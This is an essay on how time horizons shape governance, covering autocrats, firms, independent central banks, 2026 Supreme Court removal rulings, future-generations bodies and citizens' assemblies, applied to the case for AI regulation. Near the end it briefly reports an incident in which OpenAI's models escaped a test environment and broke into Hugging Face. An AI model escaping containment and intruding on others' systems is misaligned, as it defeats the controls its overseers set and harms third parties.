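Suppose a canal would cost a ruler 100 and raise the value of a village's crops by 30 a year. The ruler takes half the crop, so the canal would bring in 15 a year. A ruler who expects to stay for 20 years would collect 300 and build it. One who expects to fall in five years would collect only 75 and refuse. The second ruler would also be tempted to seize and sell a farm worth 100 if it paid 10 a year in tax, because five years of tax would bring in only 50. Olson concluded that an autocrat who does not expect to last has the incentives of a roving bandit.

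Olson thought that a democratic majority would usually govern better than even a secure autocrat. The ruler in the example gains only the tax from the canal, so would reject one that raised the crop by 8 a year, because 20 years of tax would come to 80. That canal would produce 160 for the village over the same period. A majority would count both the tax and the extra income its own members kept, so it would be more likely to build the canal. Voters may still fail to build it if they are badly informed, as Downs argued, and Olson's comparison does not include that problem.

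Long rule doesn't guarantee investment, either. Mobutu Sese Seko governed Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for almost 32 years and left most of its people poorer. One explanation for such cases, proposed by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in 2006, is that development can threaten a ruler by creating rivals with money, education and the means to organise. A dictator also has reason not to build a road that rebels could use to reach the capital, even if it would pay for itself in tax.

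### The problem of succession

Old age can make even a secure autocrat short-sighted. A ruler with five years to live has little selfish reason to build a canal that takes seven years to repay its cost, though one who hopes to pass the country to a child may build it anyway. Olson suggested that this is why subjects have often been glad when their king had an heir.

Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell (2014) studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and found that rulers were less likely to be deposed where the eldest son inherited the throne. Everyone knew who would rule next, so courtiers had less reason to back a coup, and a young heir could wait to inherit.

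Most modern autocracies have no such rule. A dictator who names a successor creates a rival with his own followers, but if he names nobody, his supporters have to prepare for a fight over who replaces him. Either way, officials must worry about surviving the transition, and they cannot count on the next ruler to continue the current ruler's plans. Elected governments also worry that their successors will cancel their policies, but politicians who lose an election normally stay free and can run again.

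Officials who serve under an autocrat may also be short-sighted. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) found that China's provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted if their provinces' economies grew quickly. Officials who expect to move on after a few years therefore have a strong reason to favour projects that raise output during their posting. If those projects pollute a river, the pollution may become a problem only for their successors, much as it would after an election.

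Many autocrats also hold elections and spend money on them. About two-fifths of the elections that de Haan and colleagues studied took place under non-democratic governments. Deficits rose around these elections too, and the researchers found no significant difference between democracies and other regimes. An autocrat who is certain to win may still want a large victory, because it discourages rivals and makes the regime look popular.

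An average can hide differences among autocracies, though. De Haan and colleagues report that Shmuel (2020), a study of 119 countries, found the largest budget cycles in weak autocracies and new democracies, and no significant cycle in strong autocracies or established democracies. The most secure autocrats may not need to buy votes, but the same may be true of politicians restrained by a free press and strict budget rules.

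### Do autocracies grow faster?

If autocrats invested more wisely than elected governments, their countries should eventually become richer. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and Robinson, tested this with data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. It estimated that 25 years after becoming a democracy, a country has a GDP per person about 20 percent higher than it would have had otherwise, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

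Comparing countries before and after they democratise can mislead, because dictatorships often fall during a slump. Suppose income drops from 100 to 90, the dictator flees, and income then returns to 100. Democracy would appear to have raised income by 11 percent, even if it would have recovered anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compared countries that democratised with others whose incomes had followed a similar path beforehand. They also used the fact that democracy tends to spread through a region in waves, which helps separate the effect of democracy from that of a country's own economic troubles.

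Their results suggest that democracies gained partly through more investment, more schooling and better health. All three have costs now and benefits later, so the finding counts against the view that elections make investment impossible. However, growth over 25 years does not show how well a government handles slower dangers, because a country can grow quickly for a generation by burning coal.

People who admire autocratic foresight usually have Singapore or recent China in mind, and seldom mention Zaire or Mao's Great Leap Forward, a drive for rapid industrial growth that caused a famine in which tens of millions of people died. To measure how much economic growth depends on the individual ruler, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, so the timing of the change was unrelated to the economy. Growth shifted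 noticeably after autocrats died, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, but they found little sign of this in democracies.

An autocracy is therefore more of a gamble. It may get a patient and competent ruler, but nobody can peacefully replace a bad one. This is a serious weakness when a technology could do irreversible harm, even if the average autocrat is as far-sighted as the average president.

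### The retiring farmer

Companies can, in theory, look further ahead than either kind of government. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong, Tabarrok (2024) argued that governments will neglect the worst risks from AI because most of the harm would fall outside their borders and after the next election. A commenter called cousin_it raised the usual objection, that firms care only about next quarter's profit, and asked why anyone would then entrust those risks to them.

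Tabarrok answered with the example of a farmer about to retire. Even in the last season, the farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil, because doing so would reduce the price of the farm. A politician about to leave office has nothing similar to sell. Tabarrok accepted that firms' incentives are badly wrong in other ways, but doubted that governments would improve them.

A hypothetical farm that will earn $50,000 a year indefinitely is worth $1 million to a buyer who wants a 5 percent return. By overworking the soil, the farmer could make an extra $60,000 this year, but the farm would then earn only $40,000 a year and sell for $800,000. The farmer would lose $200,000 in sale value to gain $60,000, so even a farmer who doesn't care what happens to the soil later has reason to protect it. This incentive depends on the buyer being able to test the soil, because a buyer who can't tell good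 land from exhausted land will pay the same for both.

A price reflects future harm only to the extent that the owner will have to bear it. Suppose a pesticide would save the farm $10,000 a year but do $30,000 a year of damage to a fishery downstream. The farm would earn $60,000 a year and its price would rise to $1.2 million, so the farmer would gain $200,000 by causing $600,000 of long-term harm. If a court made the owner pay for the damage each year, earnings would fall to $30,000 and the price to $600,000, and the farmer would stop using the pesticide.

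For a company whose owners can lose no more than the company is worth, the expected cost of a disaster to the owners is

q × p × min(H, W)

where p is the chance of the disaster, H is the harm, W is the value of the company, and q is the chance that a court makes it pay. For the developer in the opening example, the expected loss of $500 million assumed that a court was certain to make it pay. With only a one in five chance of a successful lawsuit, the loss would fall to $100 million, or 1 percent of the expected harm. More patient shareholders would not change either figure, because the calculation does not discount the future at all.

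### Do managers chase the next quarter?

The farmer owns the whole farm, but the managers of a large company usually own a small part of it and may leave before their decisions pay off. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them at American companies with traded shares. About 80 percent said they would cut spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. About 55 percent said they would delay a new project for the same reason, even if it meant a small sacrifice in value. These answers support cousin_it's view of firms. However, the question about delays covered only small sacrifices, and executives who would delay a project for three months might not abandon it.

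Research on managers' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen (2017) studied the dates on which chief executives become free to sell shares received as pay. Boards usually set these dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to depend on the company's current prospects. Growth in research spending and other investment slowed when more of a chief executive's shares were about to become saleable. Being able to sell shares soon may distort a chief executive's decisions in the way an upcoming election distorts a politician's.

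Companies also tend to demand high returns. James Poterba and Lawrence Summers (1995) found that the chief executives of large American firms required an average return of about 12 percent a year after inflation. At that rate, a benefit of $100 in 20 years is worth about $10 today. At the 3 percent rate used earlier for society as a whole, it would be worth about $55.

However, stock market investors sometimes reward companies for long-term spending. Su Han Chan, John Martin and John Kensinger (1990) found that share prices rose on average when companies announced increases in research spending, even when their current earnings had fallen. The gains were concentrated in high-technology firms. Investors have also financed young companies through years of losses. Amazon went public in 1997 and reported its first full-year profit in 2003.

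The economist Steven Kaplan made a broader objection in 2018. Critics had been accusing American companies of short-sightedness since about 1980. Kaplan argued that if they were right, decades of neglected investment should have reduced profits, but profits were close to record levels. This is good evidence against the most sweeping complaints. It is less useful for judging the harm companies do to other people, because a company that avoids paying for such harm will be more profitable.

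### Looking further, or seeing more of the harm

Cousin_it also replied to Tabarrok that the comparison with the farmer "proves too much." If politicians followed only their own interests, they would obey the highest bidder, and democracy would be pointless. Elections work to the extent that voters choose people who represent their interests, and voters' interests extend past the end of a term. The House members who took oil money voted greener before elections, which suggests that voters have some of this influence, but nothing guarantees that they will use it for the distant future.

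The opening example shows how much a government's time horizon matters. Suppose the developer's country would suffer a quarter of the $1 trillion loss, and the 1 percent chance of disaster is spread evenly over the next 20 years. A government that cared about all its citizens' losses, whenever they occurred, would count an expected harm of $2.5 billion. One that cared only about losses during its four-year term would count a fifth of that, or $500 million. If the company were sure to be held liable, its owners would also count $500 million, because they would look 20 years ahead but could lose only $50 billion.

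On these numbers, the most short-sighted government possible is as careful as a company that is sure to be held liable, and more careful than one that might escape liability. If voters make the government give even half weight to losses after its term, it counts $1.5 billion of the loss, three times as much as the company. The government of a small country that would suffer only 1 percent of the loss would count less than the company, just $100 million even if it looked 20 years ahead, and might be glad to host the developer.

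## Can institutions be designed to look further ahead than the next election?

Reformers have tried two ways of making elected governments take a longer view. One is to give certain decisions to an insulated agency, a public body whose heads politicians cannot dismiss at will. The other is to leave the decisions with politicians but change whom they have to listen to, for example by adding a commissioner for future generations or an assembly of randomly chosen citizens.

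### Promises that governments want to break

The best argument for insulated agencies starts from a problem that even a patient government would have. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. The government can announce that it will never pay for levees there, but people know that once houses exist, it will prefer building levees to letting the houses flood. So people build the houses, and the government builds the levees. A law against building there would have avoided both expenses.

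Kydland and Prescott stress that the government in such cases considers the whole future each time it decides, so it is not being short-sighted. It fails because people act on what they expect it to do later, and it has no way to bind its future decisions. This is another form of the commitment problem, and it would exist even if the same party always won.

A safety rule for AI could fail in the same way. Suppose a government says it will block any model that fails a safety test. A developer trains a model that would bring $5 billion in benefits and $3 billion in expected harm, and the model fails. Blocking it would now give up a net gain of $2 billion, so the government grants an exemption. The developer could have removed the danger for $500 million but didn't, because it expected the exemption. If nobody had been able to waive the rule, the developer would have paid for the fix, and the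 net gain would have been $4.5 billion.

### The inflation model

Central banking is where economists have worked out this problem most fully and where governments have most often acted on the answer. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, describe a government that wants to minimise a loss each year. In a simple version, the loss is

L = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

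where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and b is the value of each extra point of surprise inflation. Inflation is costly in itself, and increasingly so as it rises. But surprise inflation has benefits. It can raise employment for a while, and it reduces the real value of what the government owes. Barro and Gordon calculated that one point of surprise inflation in 1981 would have taken about $10 billion off the real value of the American public debt.

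A government with discretion chooses inflation afresh each year, taking people's expectations as given. Another point of inflation adds π to its loss and brings a benefit of b, so it raises inflation until π = b. People can work this out, so they expect inflation of b and are not surprised. The government gets inflation of b, no benefit from surprise, and a loss of ½b². A government bound to a rule of zero inflation would not surprise people either, but its loss would be zero.

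If b is 4, discretion produces 4 percent inflation and a loss of 8, while the rule produces no inflation and no loss. People doubt a promise of zero inflation because, if they believed it, the government would do better still by creating 4 percent inflation anyway, since its loss would then be 8 − 16 = −8.

A good reputation can partly replace a binding rule. In Barro and Gordon's example, people who have been deceived expect 4 percent inflation the following year, so a government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 8 now and loses 8 a year later. It will keep that promise only if it cares about next year as much as this one. If it gives next year q times the weight of this year, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is 4(1 − q)/(1 + q) percent. With q at 0.9, that is about 0.2 percent. With q at 0.5, perhaps because the government has an even chance of losing office, it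 is 1.3 percent. Short horizons therefore worsen the commitment problem but do not cause it.

Kenneth Rogoff proposed a different solution in 1985: give the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker puts four times as much weight on inflation as the public does, inflation falls from 4 percent to 1 percent. But Rogoff did not want a banker who cared only about inflation, because when an oil shock pushed up prices, such a person would cause a deep recession rather than tolerate a year of higher inflation. The arrangement works only if the government cannot overrule or dismiss the banker whenever surprise inflation would be convenient.

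### Did independent central banks lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Central bank independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment. That fits the model, in which a government gains nothing from the higher inflation.

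But Germans may have had both an independent central bank and low inflation because they hated inflation. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that financial firms, which tend to lose from inflation, campaign for independent central banks and then defend their decisions. When Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) looked at a larger group of countries and adjusted for factors such as openness to trade and political instability, independence explained very little of the difference in inflation between countries. A central bank that is independent by law also may not be independent in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence did not predict inflation in developing countries, but frequent replacement of the central bank's governor did.

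In 2010, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined 59 studies of central bank independence and inflation. They found that researchers had reported results selectively, as with budget cycles, but after correcting for this they still found an effect of independence on inflation. Britain provides a more direct test. In May 1997 a new government unexpectedly announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates, and the long-run inflation implied by bond prices soon fell by around half a percentage point. British attitudes to inflation had not changed that week, so investors must have thought the institution mattered.

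Central bank independence probably lowers inflation, though by less than the early comparisons suggested and with help from groups that want low inflation. It doesn't prevent every mistake. In 2022, inflation passed 9 percent in the United States and 11 percent in Britain, though both had independent central banks.

### Could an insulated agency do the same for AI safety?

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed conditions for this kind of delegation in *Unelected Power* (2018). Among other things, a legislature should be able to set a goal that outsiders can monitor, have good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and keep major value choices for itself. Central banks meet these conditions fairly well, but an AI safety agency would have trouble with all of them.

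Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so everyone can see when a central bank misses a 2 percent target, but nobody publishes the risk of an AI catastrophe. American nuclear regulators have a similar difficulty because serious reactor accidents are rare, so they estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. They aim for each reactor to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers have no comparable failure rates for the ways an AI model might act against people's wishes.

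A central bank's main tool is also well understood. Higher interest rates bring inflation down, usually within a couple of years, and officials may misjudge the size of the effect but seldom its direction. An AI agency could increase risk when it meant to reduce it. Delaying a careful developer's model by a year might prevent an accident, or it might let a careless foreign rival take the lead.

Barro and Gordon assume that the government wants what a typical citizen wants, and that citizens would be better off if it could commit to low inflation. An agency that delivers low inflation is then doing what citizens agree they want. Real monetary policy is more contentious, since high interest rates hurt borrowers and help savers, but few people want high or erratic inflation. People who all want safe AI can still disagree about how many medical discoveries to delay for a given reduction in risk,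 and officials have no special qualification to settle that disagreement.

These difficulties are a strong objection to delegating AI policy as a whole, but a weaker one to delegating a narrow task. A legislature could ban the release of any model that gives substantial help in making biological weapons, and let an agency determine which models do. The legislature would already have made the main value judgement, and other experts could repeat the agency's tests. Misalignment would be harder to handle this way because experts agree less about what to test for.

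### The Supreme Court's ruling on independent agencies

In the United States, Congress has lost much of its power to create such agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, has five seats with seven-year terms. By law, a president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Donald Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

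In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six to three that Congress cannot protect commissioners from dismissal if they exercise executive power. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld this protection for the same commission. The majority treated the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue for penalties as executive. An AI regulator would need at least one of these powers to stop a dangerous model.

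On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Trump had tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. The justices held, five to four, that a president needs a substantial reason to dismiss a governor and must give the governor notice of the charges and a chance to reply. The majority relied on history, seeing the Federal Reserve as the successor to two national banks that early Congresses had created and presidents could not control.

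Even this protection has gaps. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* points out that presidents have other ways to press for lower interest rates. It also notes that the ruling leaves open whether a president can fire the heads of the 12 regional reserve banks, who take turns on the committee that sets rates.

### Who should answer for a regulator's mistakes?

Chief Justice John Roberts defended the *Slaughter* ruling as a protection for voters. If one person controls all executive power, people know whom to reward when officials use it well and whom to vote out when they use it badly. Roberts also doubted that independent agencies are free of politics. A commissioner who need not fear the president still needs money and goodwill from Congress, and so may depend on Congress instead. Another argument for the ruling is that a rule that stops a president from firing regulators for being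 too strict also makes it harder to fire those who have grown too close to the industry.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that accountability to the president is only one value among several. Officials who can lose their jobs at any moment may do favours for the president's friends and punish the president's enemies. The dissenters recalled that when Congress created the FTC in 1914, it wanted a policy that would not change with each new president. They also thought presidents already had plenty of influence over the commission, since they choose its chair and help set its budget, and its priorities had shifted noticeably between administrations.

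Roberts's argument is strongest for decisions whose results voters can see before the next election. If an agency approves a model in 2027 and the harm comes in 2036, the president responsible will have left office, so voters will be able to identify whom to blame too late to influence that person. The dissenters' argument is also weak here, because commissioners with seven-year terms would probably have left by 2036 too, and insulating them removes a reason to favour the present but doesn't give them a reason to care about the future.

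The ruling may also make policy less stable. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb expects larger swings when the presidency changes hands, because a new president can replace agency heads at once (*Humphrey’s Executor Overturned*, 2026). It also reports that many commissions meant to include both parties are operating with only one or two members, all from the same party. A developer deciding whether to begin a five-year safety programme would be less able to predict which rules will apply when it ends.

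### What remains possible for an American AI regulator

The dedicated agency that Callander recommends would have to answer to the president if it wrote or enforced rules, as would the regulators that members of Congress have proposed. Congress could still give the agency expert staff and a long-term budget, and require it to publish its reasons. These measures would make political interference easier to notice, but a president could dismiss the agency's head for ignoring a request.

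An AI regulator seems unlikely to get the same exception as the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for founding-era precedents when they judge other officials' protections from removal. The First Congress chartered a bank but created nothing like an AI regulator.

Congress has more freedom with bodies that only gather information. The Supreme Court distinguished the power to enforce laws from investigative work that helps Congress legislate, and said Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions. An office that tested AI models and reported to Congress might stay independent, with a separate agency under the president acting on its findings. A president could ignore the office's warnings but would find it harder to suppress them. But the boundary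 is uncertain. The dissenters listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the bodies the ruling may affect.

Congress could also write the safety requirements into law, so that no official could waive them. It would have to amend the law whenever changes in the technology made it outdated, and a president could still decline to enforce it, because the majority considers the choice of whom to sue a core executive power. The ruling doesn't cover other countries or state governments, and states can insulate their own agencies if their constitutions allow it.

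### Four attempts to represent the future

Several countries have tried the second strategy by creating official bodies to represent future generations. These bodies have differed widely in their powers and in what became of them.

| Body | Powers | Results | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland: Committee for the Future, 1993 | Seventeen members of parliament respond to a government report on the future in each term. No power to block bills. | Regular studies of long-term trends and new technology. Little direct effect on laws. | Permanent since 2000 |
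| Israel: Commission for Future Generations, 2001 | Could demand information from ministries, comment on bills and ask for time to study them | Won changes to some bills, helped by the threat of delay | Parliament appointed no successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post |
| Hungary: ombudsman for future generations, 2008 | Could investigate complaints, mainly about the environment, and intervene in legal disputes | Investigated hundreds of complaints and helped to stop some projects | Became a deputy to a general ombudsman in 2012, with less independence |
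| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner, 2016 | Advises and reviews public bodies, which must give reasons if they reject a recommendation | Opposed a £1.4 billion motorway that the government cancelled in 2019 | Outlasted the first commissioner, whose term ended in 2023 |

The rejection of the Welsh motorway is the best-known success, but the commissioner may not have been the reason for it. Mark Drakeford, the head of the Welsh government, rejected the road partly because of its cost and said the cost alone would have been reason enough. When campaigners in Wales used the law behind the commissioner to challenge a school closure, a judge found the law's duties too general for individuals to enforce.

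Israel's commission had no formal veto, but it could block a bill that had to pass by a deadline by delaying it. Members of parliament complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. The Finnish committee is made up of members of parliament, so they have little reason to complain about outsiders. That may help explain why it has lasted and why it has seldom embarrassed a government.

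Four cases cannot show that strong powers shorten an institution's life. Hungary's government weakened many checks on its power in those years and merged several ombudsmen into one office, so it may not have objected to the ombudsman for future generations in particular. In the first ten years of the Welsh law, Labour led every Welsh government, so the commissioner did not face a change of ruling party.

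### Reforms proposed by John and MacAskill

John and MacAskill infer from Israel and Hungary that bodies with decisive powers are currently too partisan to survive a change of government, and that reformers should therefore begin with modest ones that can build support. They recommend three of these, and a fourth for the more distant future.

Their least controversial proposal is a set of research institutes inside government that would track long-term trends and forecast the effects of policy. Professional associations, rather than politicians, might choose the researchers, and the legislature might have to reply to their reports. One model is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the American Congress from 1972 to 1995 and produced about 750 studies. In a 1990 survey, 91 percent of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful. One analysis credited its work on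 synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion. A similar office could probably remain independent after *Slaughter* because it would work for Congress.

They would also require a posterity impact statement for any bill with significant effects beyond the next two to four years. It would set out the long-term consequences and how the government would reduce any harm. Whoever prepared it would give a year in the distant future the same weight as this one, although they could still allow for uncertainty or for later people being richer. By contrast, discounting at 3 percent a year turns $1 billion of harm in 100 years into about $52 million today.

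In the mild version, a politician who ignored a posterity statement would suffer only embarrassment. In the strict version, legislators would pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. John and MacAskill base the idea on environmental impact statements, which can cause long delays. Large ones in the United States have taken more than four years on average, and opponents have used them to delay railways and clean energy as well as polluting projects. A posterity statement could similarly delay an AI safety rule while developers disputed its forecasts.

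John and MacAskill's third proposal is a permanent futures assembly of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens. Members would serve for about two years on a salary similar to a legislator's, choose their own topics and call their own experts. They would not need donors or a party's support. Their advice would not bind the government, but John and MacAskill expect that ignoring it would damage a government's reputation.

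One proposal for the more distant future is an upper house of parliament for future generations, with the power to reject laws. Most members would be citizens chosen by lottery, and some would be experts. Decades later, officials would set the members' pensions based on how well their decisions had turned out. In one version, the house's members at that time would set the pensions, knowing that their own successors would judge them the same way.

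The pension scheme is ingenious, but it depends on a kind of promise that governments find hard to keep. A legislator has little reason to work for a bonus in 2060 if a parliament in 2045 may cancel it. The judges in 2060 would also struggle to give legislators credit for preventing a disaster that never happened. John and MacAskill themselves call the upper house speculative, and say it would need a culture more concerned with the long term than that of any modern country.

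### Can discussion lengthen people's horizons?

Futures assemblies would work only if ordinary people become more far-sighted when they have to justify their positions to one another. MacKenzie expects that they will. Discussion can also bring out information that voters have little reason to look for on their own. If it produces agreement across party lines, each party need worry less that the next government will cancel a policy.

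Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues tested part of this idea in Japan in 2017. Groups of three people chose between two sums of money, and the larger sum left less for the groups that followed. Only 28 percent of ordinary groups chose the smaller sum, compared with 60 percent of groups in which one member was assigned to speak for later groups. The sums were small and nobody faced an election, but the size of the difference suggests that giving someone this role matters.

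Ireland has the best record of turning citizens' deliberations into policy. A convention of citizens and politicians recommended same-sex marriage, which voters approved in 2015 with 62 percent in favour. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair then recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66 percent of voters agreed in 2018. Both decisions settled conflicts that politicians had long avoided, but neither required voters to give something up now for a greater benefit later.

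The same assembly's work on climate change is therefore more relevant. Eighty percent of its members said they would pay higher taxes on activities that emit a lot of carbon. According to John and MacAskill, its recommendations substantially shaped the government's climate plan. Parliament later passed a law raising the carbon tax every year up to 2030. Ireland also had European climate targets to meet, so it might have raised the tax anyway.

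France shows that a government can take credit for consulting citizens and then choose which of their proposals to act on. In 2019 Emmanuel Macron convened 150 citizens to propose climate policies and promised to pass their ideas on "without filter." They made 149 proposals. Macron rejected a few outright, and the government weakened or postponed many others. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. The damage to the government's reputation did not stop Macron from winning re-election the following year.

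A 2020 OECD report covered nearly 300 citizens' assemblies, juries and similar bodies, but had information on whether their recommendations were carried out for only 55. In about three-quarters of those, public authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in 11 percent they carried out none. The record across all of these bodies is probably worse, because organisers have more reason to follow up and publicise successes. Authorities can also carry out more than half of the recommendations by adopting the easy ones and leaving the expensive ones.

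Ireland's assemblies on marriage and abortion succeeded with an advantage that most assemblies lack. Changing the Irish constitution requires a referendum, so the public could confirm the assemblies' proposals. Voters can also refuse, as they did in March 2024, when they rejected two amendments on family and care by large margins. An assembly on gender equality had recommended changes in these areas, though the government had altered the wording.

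In AI oversight, an assembly could help with the value judgements that make delegation difficult, such as how much benefit to give up for a given reduction in risk. It would be less suited to judging whether a particular model is safe, and its members would depend on whoever chose the experts who briefed them.

### Why strong institutions are hard to keep

A short-sighted majority can ignore an assembly that only advises, and it has a reason to change the law if an agency can overrule it. The economist Bennett McCallum raised the second problem in 1995 as an objection to Rogoff's solution. He argued that delegation moves the commitment problem without removing it, because a government tempted to break its promise about inflation is also tempted to break its promise to leave the central bank alone.

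The Supreme Court recounts in *Cook* that presidents appointed only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1816. Andrew Jackson attacked the bank as a tool of the rich, vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832 and easily won re-election. The Court concludes that the bank's independence led to its downfall. Congress did not create another central bank for almost 80 years, during which the country went through five major financial panics. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan removed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 while pressing for lower interest rates, and inflation passed 80 percent in 2022.

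Writing an institution into the constitution makes it harder to remove, but also makes a badly designed one harder to repair, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes every year. This protection can also fail, as in Hungary, where the ruling party had the two-thirds majority it needed to write a new constitution. Even institutions with little power can be abolished. The Office of Technology Assessment could not block anything, but a new majority in Congress still closed it in 1995 to save about $22 million a year.

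Investors, as well as laws, protect central banks. When a government threatens a central bank, investors may demand higher interest rates on government debt within hours. Closing an AI safety agency would bring no such immediate penalty, and developers' share prices might even rise. The agency would be harder to close if other people came to rely on its work. For example, if insurers charged less for models it had approved, closing it would immediately raise their customers' premiums.

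Even an agency with such allies would be most vulnerable when it used its powers. Blocking a popular model would anger the people who wanted to use it, and they would never see any disaster the decision had prevented.

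## Would government control make powerful AI safer or more dangerous?

Even an agency that politicians can close might be better than no agency at all. Tabarrok, who compared politicians unfavourably with a retiring farmer, thinks it could be worse. His argument in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* has four premises:

1. Most of the cost of an AI catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after its leaders' terms of office, so governments will ignore it.
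2. Governments want military advantage over one another, so they will push the most dangerous uses of AI forward.
3. Small, organised groups will shape whatever rules a government adopts.
4. When safety campaigners do win, other people will redirect the powers they have created.

If all this is true, the people most worried about AI have good reason not to hand it to governments.

### Nuclear power and environmental review

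Tabarrok's main precedent is nuclear technology. Governments built nuclear weapons until the world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Meanwhile, safety rules helped make nuclear power plants slow and expensive to build. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, then ordered none for almost 30 years. Tabarrok expects governments to do the same with AI, holding back useful applications while multiplying deadly ones.

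Safety rules were only one reason for the cancellations. Demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and interest rates were high. More importantly, the nuclear arms race would have happened even without strict rules for power stations. Mathers made the same point about AI in a comment on Tabarrok's essay, arguing that military and civilian policy are separate decisions, so a bad military policy is no argument against a good civilian one.

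Governments also did more to limit nuclear weapons than Tabarrok's account suggests. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, with about 12,000 warheads between them. Treaties and inspections are part of the reason the number of countries stayed low, which shows that governments can sometimes restrain themselves when faced with a global danger.

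His other precedent is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, an early victory for the American environmental movement. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it. Opponents can sue over gaps in the study, whatever their motives, though the act does not forbid harmful projects. Tabarrok says it now obstructs clean energy. Michael Bennon and Devin Wilson (2023) examined 355 large energy and transport projects that needed a full study, and found that opponents had sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects and half of the pipelines. Most solar farms never need a full study, but those that do are often the largest.

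This is good evidence that a safety law can end up working against its supporters. However, the trouble comes from designing the law around a procedure that anyone can use to cause delay. Opponents of solar farms could not use the American limits on lead in petrol that way. Congress has also begun to repair the act. In 2023 it set a two-year deadline for full studies, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 73 to 25 in November 2026 to advance a bill that would change the permitting process again. But Congress took 53 years to set a deadline, which would be far too slow for AI.

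### Bad on average, or bad in every case?

Levin, another commenter, objected that even if governments regulate badly by default, this does not show that any specific rule would do net harm. Suppose Congress could pass any of ten AI laws, of which seven would each do 1 unit of harm and three would each do 2 units of good. The average law would be slightly harmful, but people could still campaign for one of the three good ones.

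Tabarrok's premise about redirection is his best answer. Campaigners can choose which bill to support, but they can't choose what Congress turns it into. If a campaign for a good law has a chance p of producing it, and otherwise produces a harmful one, its expected value is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which is positive if p is more than one in three. The numbers are invented, but they turn a dispute about government in general into a narrower one about how often campaigners lose control of a bill.

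Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI because he doubted it would behave responsibly, replied that a world without regulation would be worse. This is the comparison Demsetz asked for. Without rules, developers still have to race one another, and their owners cannot lose more than their companies are worth. A government would have to add a lot of danger of its own to be worse than no regulation.

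### How well have the premises held up?

The premise about borders is still sound. A government that counts only its own citizens' losses will take too little care, though it may still count more losses than the developer does. The premise about terms of office is weaker than it was, because some of the harm from AI no longer looks distant. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, a law firm's summary, describes members of Congress hurrying to propose safeguards afterwards, though none had become law by early December. The break-in gave politicians who respond mainly to recent events a reason to act, and it did far less damage than the disasters they might now prevent. Other dangers may not be preceded by a less damaging incident like this one.

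Mathers seems right that a rule for companies need not encourage a military arms race. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so European legislators treated regulating companies and regulating military use as separate decisions. The exemption also gives Tabarrok some support, because it leaves the uses he fears most outside the law. Some kinds of civilian control also help the military. An agency that examines every model before release learns what each model can do before anyone else, and officials could withhold a powerful hacking tool from the public while using it themselves.

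Organised groups have tried to shape the rules. Anthropic, a frontier developer that presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, circulated its own draft federal bill in 2026. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

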